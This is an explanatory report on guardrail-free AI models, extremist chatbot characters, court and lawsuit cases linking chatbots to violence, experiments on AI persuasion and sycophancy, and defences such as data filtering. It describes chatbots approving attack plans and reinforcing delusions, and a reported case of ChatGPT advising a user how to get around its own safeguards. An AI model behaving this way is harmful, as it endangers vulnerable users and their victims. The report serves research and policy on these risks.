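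The number of apps built on stripped models seems to depend more on how easy the models are to install than on how many exist. Developers published about 30 of these apps a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of this growth came before the new tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to software that made existing models easier to install.

### Why a download is not a user

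None of these totals is a count of separate models. 10a Labs found that other people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, and almost three-quarters of the models on Lin and colleagues' list were compressed copies. The most downloaded model on that list, with nearly 20 million downloads, was an ordinary base model from Mistral that nobody had stripped. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the 8,608 probably include some models that still refuse harmful requests, and the search would have missed stripped models whose names contained none of the terms.

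Download counts are even harder to interpret. The repository doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and one person may download it again for every new computer or rented server. A model can also have more users than downloads, because a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers, and friends can share copies without visiting the site. One popular unmodified model had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected the data, nearly as many as all the models in the survey combined.

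ThreatDown reports 22 million downloads of guardrail-free models in 30 days, about half the all-time total Sokhansanj counted. Interest may have grown that quickly, or automated systems may be downloading the same files repeatedly. Download counts don't show which explanation is right or what anyone asked the models to do.

Many of the uses are legitimate. A security researcher may need a model that will discuss an attack to defend against it, and a novelist may want one that can write a believable murderer. Of the 1,643 apps that 10a Labs found, 37 percent were general chatbots, and cybersecurity tools and document processors made up 16 percent each. An office that handles crime reports has good reason to use a model that won't refuse to summarise them. Lin and colleagues also found 390 models advertised for medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless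 questions.

The study classed 25 percent of the apps as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Explicitly malicious apps were those whose makers intended them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of guardrails. GPT-5 did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy, so these shares are approximate. 10a Labs does not name extremist recruitment as a category. The apps also had small audiences. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars (public bookmarks), or roughly seven each.

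Unrestricted agents are mostly distributed openly. NPR points out that people download the software from well-known public sites, although Representative Andy Ogles said in a video after NCITE's demonstration for Congress that some of it was available on a kind of black market. In NCITE's account of the event, Ogles described most of the tools as "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", which is closer to the truth and probably more worrying.

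### Extremist characters

The easiest way to make a violent companion is on a platform for user-made characters. For *Character Flaws*, a report for the research company Graphika, López G., Siegel and McAweeney (2025) searched five of the most prominent platforms for extremist characters in January 2025. All five had characters that expressed hatred or violent extremism, but none had more than 50, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made characters. On a platform with 100,000 characters, 50 would be one in 2,000.

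Few of these characters resembled a recruiter. The characters included six versions of Adolf Hitler and nearly a dozen of the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. Others were racist caricatures that the user was supposed to abuse. Most of the mass shooter characters seemed to exist for erotic play, with the killings as a backstory. Graphika noticed that people who make other kinds of harmful characters often help one another with advice and competitions, while those who made purely ideological extremists seemed to work alone.

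The true number was probably higher, since the researchers searched for keywords and some makers deliberately misspell names to get past filters. The study is also nearly two years old. The number of characters is a poor measure of their reach, because one popular character can have more conversations than 49 others combined. Even so, if many extremists had been building recruiters on these platforms, the search would probably have found more than a few dozen on each.

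Even a simple character can play a recruiter. GNET describes Hall's conversation on Character.AI with a character presented by its creator as a senior Islamic State commander. The character praised the group enthusiastically and tried to recruit him. Its creator may have been a real supporter, a prankster or someone curious to see what would happen, and Hall was careful not to present the episode as proof that the threat had arrived.

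### How far extremist projects have got

Extremists have noticed that some AI systems refuse fewer requests than others. Lowy Institute's *How extremists are manipulating AI chatbots* reports that members of some extremist forums recommend sites with weaker protections and discuss which of their prompts got them banned from mainstream products. A counter-extremism group cited by NPR says someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Such claims are easy to make, and even if this one is true, the AI assisted the user rather than encouraging violence.

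Rinaldo Nazzaro, the founder of the Base, a neo-Nazi group that Canada lists as a terrorist organisation, has gone further and recommended a product. According to 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI*, he directed his followers to an existing company's model in case they needed information from a fully uncensored AI. His posts had a small audience and drew little engagement, and 404 Media saw no evidence of whether or how followers used the model. He also told them that it wasn't a chatbot and that they couldn't have a conversation with it, so he was recommending a reference tool rather than a companion.

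FuehrerLLM is closer to an agent designed for recruitment. Sarah Womer, an analyst who studies how violent groups use digital platforms, described the project in *FuehrerLLM*, a February 2026 article in Small Wars Journal. According to the article, its makers want to promote Nazi ideology and have aimed their recruitment at the United States, Germany and Argentina. The project combines a language model with a gaming environment, and possibly with cryptocurrency funding, which could help it survive if payment companies cut it off. A page on X claimed that an automated version of the project was already running the page.

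Small Wars Journal calls FuehrerLLM early-stage and doesn't report any users or recruits. The project is good evidence that some extremists want their own AI, but much weaker evidence that they can make one a lonely person would want to talk to every day. Gab's Arya works and has an audience, but Gab already owned a social network.

RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* predicts that lone extremists will use AI agents that seek out converts on their own, and argues that this is no longer just theoretical. Such an agent could help a recruiter who lacks an audience, but it would have to approach strangers on platforms that can detect and ban it. Neither the Base nor FuehrerLLM provides an example of such an agent working.

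### Whether terrorists would adopt them

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, doubt that such tools will make much difference. They argue that a technology attracts terrorists if it is cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt, although they admit that nobody has properly tested the lists of qualities they rely on. Terrorists were attacking people with knives and vehicles while presidents and prime ministers were warning about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. According to the paper, AI can help terrorists write propaganda or research a target faster, but this makes them more efficient without giving them fundamentally new powers.

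They consider radicalising chatbots conceivable, but note that no study has yet shown how to automate a process as complex and social as radicalisation. They also suggest reasons terrorists might not want to try. Jihadist movements value religious authority and are unlikely to delegate it to an algorithm. A group that relies on AI may lose its supporters' respect, and it may worry that someone is monitoring what it types.

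CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and widely available tools instead of building advanced systems, and that the effects will be cumulative rather than transformative. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, also find that AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios, such as propaganda and planning, but note that small efficiency gains can build up over time.

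Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but argues that, by their own standards, a stripped model on a private computer is close to an ideal terrorist technology. It is cheap, simple to use, easy to adapt and hard to detect. The user needs no account, no company keeps a record of the conversation, and nobody can take the model away.

His reply is strong on availability and the fear of being watched. It does less to answer the sceptics' doubts about effect, since a tool can be cheap and private but still fail to recruit anyone. But the sceptics' account of history partly supports him. Glazzard and colleagues observe that terrorists have been early adopters of communication technologies, from newspapers to social media, even when they kept to familiar weapons, and a companion agent is a communication technology. Their point about religious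 authority also has less force for a lone attacker who doesn't need a movement's approval.

### What the hardware allows

Hadley is referring to the most capable open-weight models, which are not cheap or simple to run. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 16 gigabytes. Sokhansanj found that 8 billion parameters was the most common size among modified models, and notes that a model of this size fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the memory needed to about 4 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy, and some smartphones can run models compressed in this way.

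By the same arithmetic, the largest models are far too big for ordinary home computers. Moonshot's model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 5,600 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1,400 after the same compression. That would fill nearly 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, without counting memory for the conversation. Hobbyists have already run heavily compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, on expensive home machines, so the limit isn't fixed. But for now, the private, untraceable model that Hadley describes is a small or medium one.

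He regards the hardware as a logistical obstacle, not a safety feature, because someone in a permissive country could run a huge model stripped of its guardrails and sell access to it. This is plausible, but outsiders might then be able to see the misuse, because the seller's customers, payments and computing supplier could each leave a trail that a model on a home computer would not.

### Why a maker might not bother

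A small model is enough for a companion that encourages violence, so hardware rarely determines whether someone can build one. A better reason to expect few purpose-built agents is that ordinary products already provide some of what such agents would offer. Futurism reports that nine of the ten chatbots tested by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate failed to "reliably discourage would-be attackers". Someone who wants approval for a violent plan may be able to get it from an app they already have.

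Running one's own agent still has advantages, because no company can ban the user, correct the persona after a scandal or pass the conversation to the police. The forum members who discuss their bans evidently care about this. But privacy appeals most to people who already know they want to commit violence and have to hide it, and they may need the least encouragement.

A recruiter wants to reach people who have not yet decided on violence. They are mostly on popular platforms, where companies can see his agent and remove it. Running the agent on private computers makes it much harder to remove, but he then has to persuade each new user to install it, and anyone willing to do that probably already listens to him.

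## Whether encouragement from a chatbot leads to violence

Several people have attacked others after long conversations with chatbots, but proving that the conversations caused the attacks is hard. In the best-documented case, the man had chosen his target and bought his weapon before he created his companion chatbot. The evidence in most of the newer cases comes from lawsuits that no court has decided, and experiments have measured changes in opinion, not violence. The public record of these cases does not show that anyone built any of the chatbots to encourage violence.

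### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a metal mask and a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including a rarely used one under the Treason Act 1842, so no jury heard the evidence. The judge heard from psychiatrists over six days, and *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes the months leading up to that morning in detail.

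Chail's companion was called Sarai. He made it with Replika a year before ChatGPT existed. The prosecution showed many of the messages in court, and BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reproduces some of them. Together, the two sources give this order of events:

| Date in 2021 | What Chail did | How Sarai replied |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Made a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar | – |
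| February to April | Applied for military and police jobs, in some cases to get near the royal family | – |
| September | Searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" | – |
| 9 November | Bought the crossbow | – |
| 2 December | Joined Replika and created Sarai | – |
| 5 December | Said he was an assassin and asked if Sarai still loved him | "Absolutely I do" |
| 11 December | Said he would probably die achieving his purpose | Wanted to prevent that, and said his purpose was to live |
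| 17 December | Said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | Called this "very wise" |
| 22 December | Asked if he could go after his target earlier than planned | Reassured him that this would be all right |
| 24 December | Said he would die the next day | Would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death |

Sarai encouraged him by approving of the plan, flattering him about his training and accepting a change to the timing, but it gave him almost no practical help. He wrote in his journal that Sarai told him his target would be at a castle, but he also heard a voice in his head that he identified with Sarai, so even this remark may not have come from the app.

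Sarai can't have given Chail the idea, though, because Hilliard found that he had it before he used the chatbot and before he became mentally ill. The chatbot might have made him more likely to go through with it. Chail expected the guards to kill him, and he told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivation. He and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC, which is over 200 a day.

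The psychiatrists disagreed more about his diagnosis than about the chatbot's influence. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought he had become psychotic and that his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, didn't think he was psychotic, but accepted that the chatbot's supportive programming may have strengthened his intentions. Neither could say how much difference the chatbot made.

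Chail's history makes the chatbot's effect particularly hard to isolate. Since childhood he had experienced four imaginary figures, three men and a woman, and he came to believe that the woman and Sarai were the same being. He told Blackwood that the figures, too, said he was on the right path. Without Replika, he would not have received thousands of affectionate messages, but he would still have had the figures' approval.

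Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police that while he was hiding in the grounds, he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, decided that he wasn't a killer and walked up to the officer. Sarai had sent that message within a fortnight of approving of the killing. Chail had an obvious reason to claim that he had changed his mind, but Hilliard accepted that he remembered the message and abandoned the plan.

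Hilliard concluded that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas Day, after a gradual decline that began in September at the earliest. He still found Chail significantly responsible, because Chail had formed the plan while he was well. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a high-security hospital, and five more years under supervision. Hilliard had to assess Chail's culpability, not Replika's, and made no finding about whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

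### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

Police say that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, beat and strangled his mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut home they shared, and then killed himself. He had posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he wasn't mentally ill and had a divine purpose. The chatbot also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

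The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including some about his mother, whom he killed. Her estate goes further, alleging that over months the chatbot taught him to trust nobody else and turned her into an enemy in his mind. His own estate is also suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him to end her life, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. But the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself, and when her estate sued, it said that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. OpenAI's statement at the time didn't address the merits of the allegations.

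On the public evidence, ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusion but not the killing. That may not have made it much safer. A man who believes that his mother is poisoning him can decide on his own that he needs to stop her, and a test that checks only for approval of violence would miss the conversation that led him to that decision. Soelberg was already unstable when he started using the chatbot, as the plaintiffs acknowledge, so he might have become just as suspicious of her without it. The judge in the federal case noted that what caused her death and what caused his suicide are not necessarily the same question, and he has not decided either one.

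### The French teenager and two other early cases

A 17-year-old in France allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack, which the authorities foiled. According to Allen, the boy claims the chatbot also partly radicalised him. If that is true, his case is the clearest example of a mainstream chatbot helping to create a political motive as well as helping with a plan. But a defendant benefits from sharing the blame, and people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. The alleged help with the attack is easier to check, since investigators can compare his questions with his preparations.

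Allen also describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with a long history of mental illness. Taylor was deeply attached to a ChatGPT persona called Juliet and believed that OpenAI had murdered her. Police shot him dead in June 2025 after he wielded a knife. In Allen's account, the apparent loss of the companion drove him to violence, with no mention of encouragement from it. A company that withdraws a dangerous companion may therefore need to consider how its most attached users will react.

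Plaintiffs in a December 2024 Texas lawsuit allege that a Character.AI chatbot suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. Such a message would be a kind of encouragement, but the allegation is not evidence that it led to a killing.

### Tumbler Ridge

The most serious case of 2026 is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people, including her mother, her stepbrother and five pupils, and then herself. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the risk wasn't "credible and imminent" and only banned the account.

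She then evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had named her (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted police (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026).

OpenAI has confirmed that she discussed violence with its chatbot and that it knew about this. What the chatbot said to her is much less certain. In September Mother Jones published what it said were parts of the chats, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that, in Mother Jones' account, ChatGPT advised her on how to get around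 its own safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. Helping her in this way would be a serious failure, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot made her want to kill.

Victims and their families make two claims in their lawsuits, and each needs different evidence. The Guardian (2026) reports that 30 suits filed in September allege that ChatGPT induced the attacker to carry out the attack. To prove this, the plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot influenced her. The New York Times (2026) reports their other claim, that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account, which could be true even if all the chatbot's replies were harmless.

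The public may soon be able to judge the first claim, because a California judge has ordered the release of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The most useful evidence would show whether her intention changed over time and, if so, whether the changes came before or after the chatbot's encouragement.

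### Other recent cases

Plaintiffs also blame ChatGPT for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged the attack, and OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A woman whose husband died says that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Proof that it helped with planning wouldn't establish that it encouraged the attack.

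A San Francisco case looks more like Soelberg's. The *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o convinced a 53-year-old entrepreneur that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and was threatening a trillion-dollar industry. His former partner, who is suing OpenAI, says he harassed her as his delusions grew. Hoodline's *S.F. Woman Says ChatGPT Fueled Ex’s Violent Spiral* (2026) reports that police arrested him in January on charges that include a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. An arrest doesn't prove the charges, and neither source quotes the chatbot approving of an assault.

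In November a North Carolina man sued OpenAI over his wife's alleged attempt to murder him. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusion that he was abusive, then wrote a "personalized plan" to kill him and get away with it. So far this is only his side's account. If the messages support it, the chatbot both strengthened a motive and helped with a plan, which would make this one of the strongest cases linking a chatbot to violence.

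In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reviewed the messages and told the FBI, and the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had written about where she spent her time and how he would approach her, and claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer said he owned none. The report doesn't mention any encouragement from the chatbot, so he seems only to have used it as a confidant, and the case doesn't show whether encouragement leads to violence.

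In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI had served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker counts assistance, so it provides little evidence about encouragement, and a death linked to an AI tool might have happened without it. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, the North Carolina case is the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in under two years, but the husband survived, so at least one of the ten isn't a homicide.

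Both tallies could be too low. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism notes that prosecutions appear months or years after the conduct and include only the cases that result in charges. The tallies also favour products like ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users, keeps records and belongs to a company worth suing. If an attacker had used a model stripped of its guardrails at home, the victims' families would have no obvious company to sue.

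### Experiments on belief

Experiments avoid much of this uncertainty because researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare the groups afterwards. These experiments leave little doubt that even a short conversation can change what people believe.

Some of the best evidence is reassuring. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three exchanges, using evidence that answered each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later.

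Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans each talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without guardrails was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and participants rated the chatbot more favourably when it argued for the theory. The ordinary GPT-4o had very similar effects, so its guardrails did little to prevent this kind of persuasion.

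Two other results from the experiment are more reassuring. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A recruiter would do neither, but a person who hears opposing arguments from someone else may recover fairly quickly, which is one reason isolated users are at greater risk.

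The largest experiments concern ordinary politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive, but the more persuasive models tended to make more false claims. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect on opinions remained a month later.

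Tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little, which is evidence against the idea that a companion is dangerous because it knows its user well. But the models had only some basic information about each participant, whereas a companion might know who humiliated the user and when. Such facts could matter a lot in a conversation about revenge, even if they would probably be of little use in an argument about taxes.

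Sycophancy is closer to what most companions do, since they agree with the user instead of trying to convert him. Allen draws on evidence that it may increase "attitude extremity and overconfidence", a phrase that matches the title of a 2025 paper by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In the paper's three experiments, with 3,285 people and four political topics, brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable version more and considered it unbiased.

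The researchers also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that the shift in attitudes came mainly from a one-sided choice of facts, while emotional validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the finding by Dukić and colleagues that a chatbot can sympathise with a user and still disagree. If the result holds for companions, a company could keep its companion warm and reduce the risk by making it mention facts that count against the user's view.

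One study examined personal quarrels, which are closer to the grievances behind many attacks. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, a sycophantic chatbot made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These effects are very far from hurting anyone, but someone who is certain he is right and doesn't want to make peace is easier to encourage to violence.

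### From an opinion to an attack

None of these experiments measured violence, and a 16-point shift in opinion can't be used to calculate how much closer someone is to an attack. Most people with extreme beliefs never attack anybody. Beyond holding such beliefs, an attacker has to decide that violence is justified, that he should be the one to commit it and that he can accept prison or death. Then he has to find a target and a weapon, and keep his nerve.

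A chatbot may also make someone more willing to act without changing their opinions. Chail's resentment about Amritsar was long-standing, but Sarai seems to have influenced his willingness to die. A questionnaire about his political views in December 2021 might have found no change. Experiments that measure opinion could therefore overstate the danger among ordinary people and miss it among the few who already have a motive.

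Study participants also differ from Soelberg and Chail, who spent weeks or months talking to a chatbot they believed was conscious or an angel. Most participants are paid volunteers who talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and know they are taking part in research. Researchers usually have good reasons to exclude people in a mental health crisis, but those people's reactions matter most here.

A direct experiment would assign people to either a companion that urges violence or a neutral one, then count the attacks in each group. This would be unethical because the researchers would be trying to cause the harm they wanted to measure, the victims would never have agreed to take part, and nobody could undo an attack. Stopping the experiment when someone seemed about to act wouldn't solve the problem, because no one can reliably tell who is about to act, and a violent intention strengthened by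 the experiment may persist after it ends.

A company could run a safer experiment by randomly giving some users a chatbot that challenges grievances more firmly than usual, then comparing how often violent thoughts return in each group. Everyone would get at least the normal protection. Researchers could also study the effect of a sudden change in a model, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update in 2025. But that version was available for only days, far too short a time to change the number of attacks measurably.

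### Coincidence among millions of users

Counting attacks by people whoталked to a chatbot doesn't show whether the chatbot caused them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 million people use a chatbot regularly, and that one person in 500,000 attacks somebody over a grievance each year, whether or not they use it. About 100 users will then commit an attack every year. If a fifth of them have discussed their grievance with the chatbot, there will be 20 attacks a year with an alarming transcript, even though the chatbot caused none of them.

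Now suppose that the chatbot raises the risk by a tenth, so that the expected number of attacks rises from 100 to 110 a year. The ten extra attacks would be terrible but hard to detect, because a yearly count that averages 100 will vary between about 80 and 120 in most years by chance alone. Researchers would need about eight years of data to have a good chance of detecting the increase, and by then the chatbot would have caused some 80 attacks. Even this estimate assumes that they know the normal rate exactly and that nothing else changes it.

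Transcripts could reveal the problem sooner. If the chatbot caused ten extra attacks, all ten attackers must have talked to it, so the number of alarming transcripts a year would rise from 20 to about 30. That is much easier to detect than a rise from 100 attacks to 110. But researchers would need to know that a harmless chatbot would produce about 20 such transcripts, and nobody has that figure for any real product. Companies could help to estimate it by letting researchers study how often people with violent intentions confide in different chatbots.

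The difficulty is different with a small agent made by a recruiter, because its users wouldn't be ordinary. At the same invented rate, 10,000 ordinary users would commit one attack every 50 years, so a single attack would look very suspicious. But if the agent attracted people who were already 50 times as likely to attack someone, one attack a year would be normal even if the agent had no influence on them.

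Given the same numbers, the unethical experiment would hardly be practical either. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, researchers would need to follow about 12 million people in each group for a year. If the chatbot did double the risk, the experiment would cause roughly 24 additional attacks.

### Small nudges, violent films and games

Hadley argues that a chatbot can help an attacker in small ways that people miss when they look for one decisive piece of information. Even if it withholds dangerous instructions, it may help the user refine his reasons for choosing a target, remove a hesitation, or make him feel that somebody takes his project seriously. Hadley thinks these effects add up over a long conversation, especially for someone who is radicalising himself.

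Whether the effects add up depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose a companion moves a user one point closer to violence every day on an imaginary scale. If nothing fades, he will have moved 90 points in three months. If half of the accumulated effect fades before the next day, he will never get beyond two points. In the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, part of the effect lasted for weeks, which favours Hadley. But those experiments didn't repeat the persuasion every day, and a tenth conversation on the same subject may well have less effect than the first.

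The nudges also have to encourage the same thing, and Sarai's didn't. Hadley's argument is therefore stronger for an agent designed to encourage violence, since it could keep returning to the same grievance. Among the real cases, Soelberg's fits the argument best, because the lawsuit in his case describes months of messages that reinforced the same suspicions. Chail's fits less well because his intention was already firm when the conversations began.

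Allen's comparison with films and books suggests that such cases will be very rare. Besides John Hinckley and *Taxi Driver*, Allen mentions Mark David Chapman, who identified with the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye* before murdering John Lennon, and several defendants who said they had believed they were living in *The Matrix*. Millions of people enjoyed these works without hurting anybody. Their makers could hardly have predicted the few who did, and it would be odd to call any of the works a general cause of violence.

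The comparison is a good reason not to judge a product by its most unusual user, and research on violent video games supports it. But a study of average players can easily miss a very rare effect. If a game made one player in a million commit an attack, a study of 10,000 players would have a 99 percent chance of including none of them. A chatbot study that found no average change in aggression could miss a rare effect in the same way.

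A chatbot can also answer questions, which a film can't. Hinckley had to imagine what the actress Jodie Foster would think of his plan, whereas Chail could ask Sarai and get approval within seconds. So Allen is probably right that chatbots are the greater risk, but there could still be only a handful of attacks among hundreds of millions of users.

Hadley may therefore be right about how a chatbot influences a vulnerable person, even if chatbots will push few people into violence, as the comparison with films suggests. Both can be true unless companions start to reach many more people who are already close to violence. The Tumbler Ridge conversations could help test Hadley's argument. If Van Rootselaar's intention was fixed from her first messages, accumulated nudges probably mattered little. If it grew after repeated encouragement, his argument would gain some support, although an illness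 or events in her life could produce the same pattern.

### When a chatbot turns someone away

A chatbot that can strengthen an intention can presumably weaken one too. The experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that a chatbot can weaken false beliefs, and Claude tried to discourage most of the supposed attackers in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. Chail expected to die, and Sarai had told him that it wanted him to live. His surrender is the only case here in which a chatbot's words seem to have helped stop a real attack, though Sarai wasn't designed to do this.

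Chatbots may have talked other people out of attacks, but such cases would be very hard to find. Someone who drops a planned attack after talking to a chatbot has every reason to keep quiet about it, and his case leads to no police investigation, lawsuit or published transcript. Lists of incidents therefore include the conversations that ended in violence but omit nearly all of those that prevented it, so they can't show whether ordinary chatbots cause more attacks than they prevent.

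The maker of an agent built to encourage violence would want to remove the replies that might save someone. Training it to approve of attacks might not be enough, because Sarai approved of Chail's attack, yet the message he remembered in the castle grounds was about his own life, not the Queen's. To prevent such a reply, the maker would need a companion that expresses love for its user but no concern about whether he dies, and a lonely person might find that much less convincing.

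## What technical and platform defences can stop

Most defences need the cooperation of whoever controls the model at the time. The original developer controls it before release, repositories and app stores influence how it spreads, and a companion company controls its own service. Once somebody runs a private copy at home, the only remaining defences are the people around the user and any safeguards built into the weights.

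| When it acts | Defence | Works best against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Filtering the training data | Anyone who wants help with weapons | Anyone who wants encouragement |
| Before release | Training that resists tampering | People with little skill or patience | Skilled hobbyists, and anyone who downloads their work |
| After modification | Safety repair | Accidents at a careless company | Anyone who wants the safety gone |
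| At distribution | Rules of repositories, app stores and inference providers | A recruiter who needs a large audience | Someone who already has a copy |
| In use | Monitoring, crisis responses and age checks | Harm on a company's own service | Private use |

### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous subjects out of pre-training so that the model never learns them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this using biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. A gentler version used a second program to check some of these documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

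The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered ones did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text meant to teach them the missing biology. That is more than ten times as much as methods that act on a finished model had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so a company is unlikely to undo this defence by accident.

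O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not much, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think finding good training text may be the bigger obstacle. The harmless material they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

Later experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. An attacker needed roughly ten times as much text to restore the knowledge to a 1.8-billion-parameter model filtered this way as to one that had undergone "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training.

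Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the filtered-out documents to push the model away from the subject at regular intervals during pre-training. Their billion-parameter model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may be larger still in the models people use. But the billion-parameter model still needed only about two million tokens, or as much text as 15 to 20 novels.

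These results come from each team's own tests, and success with one model doesn't guarantee success with another. Casper and colleagues mention an ineffective attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Removing all the harmful data leaves the model with no information about that data, but doesn't determine how quickly the model could learn it later. The model's knowledge of safe subjects may help it learn the harmful material faster.

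### Why filtering does little against encouragement

Filtering training data is much less effective at shaping a model's attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Other researchers have found that such filtering can even make a model easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

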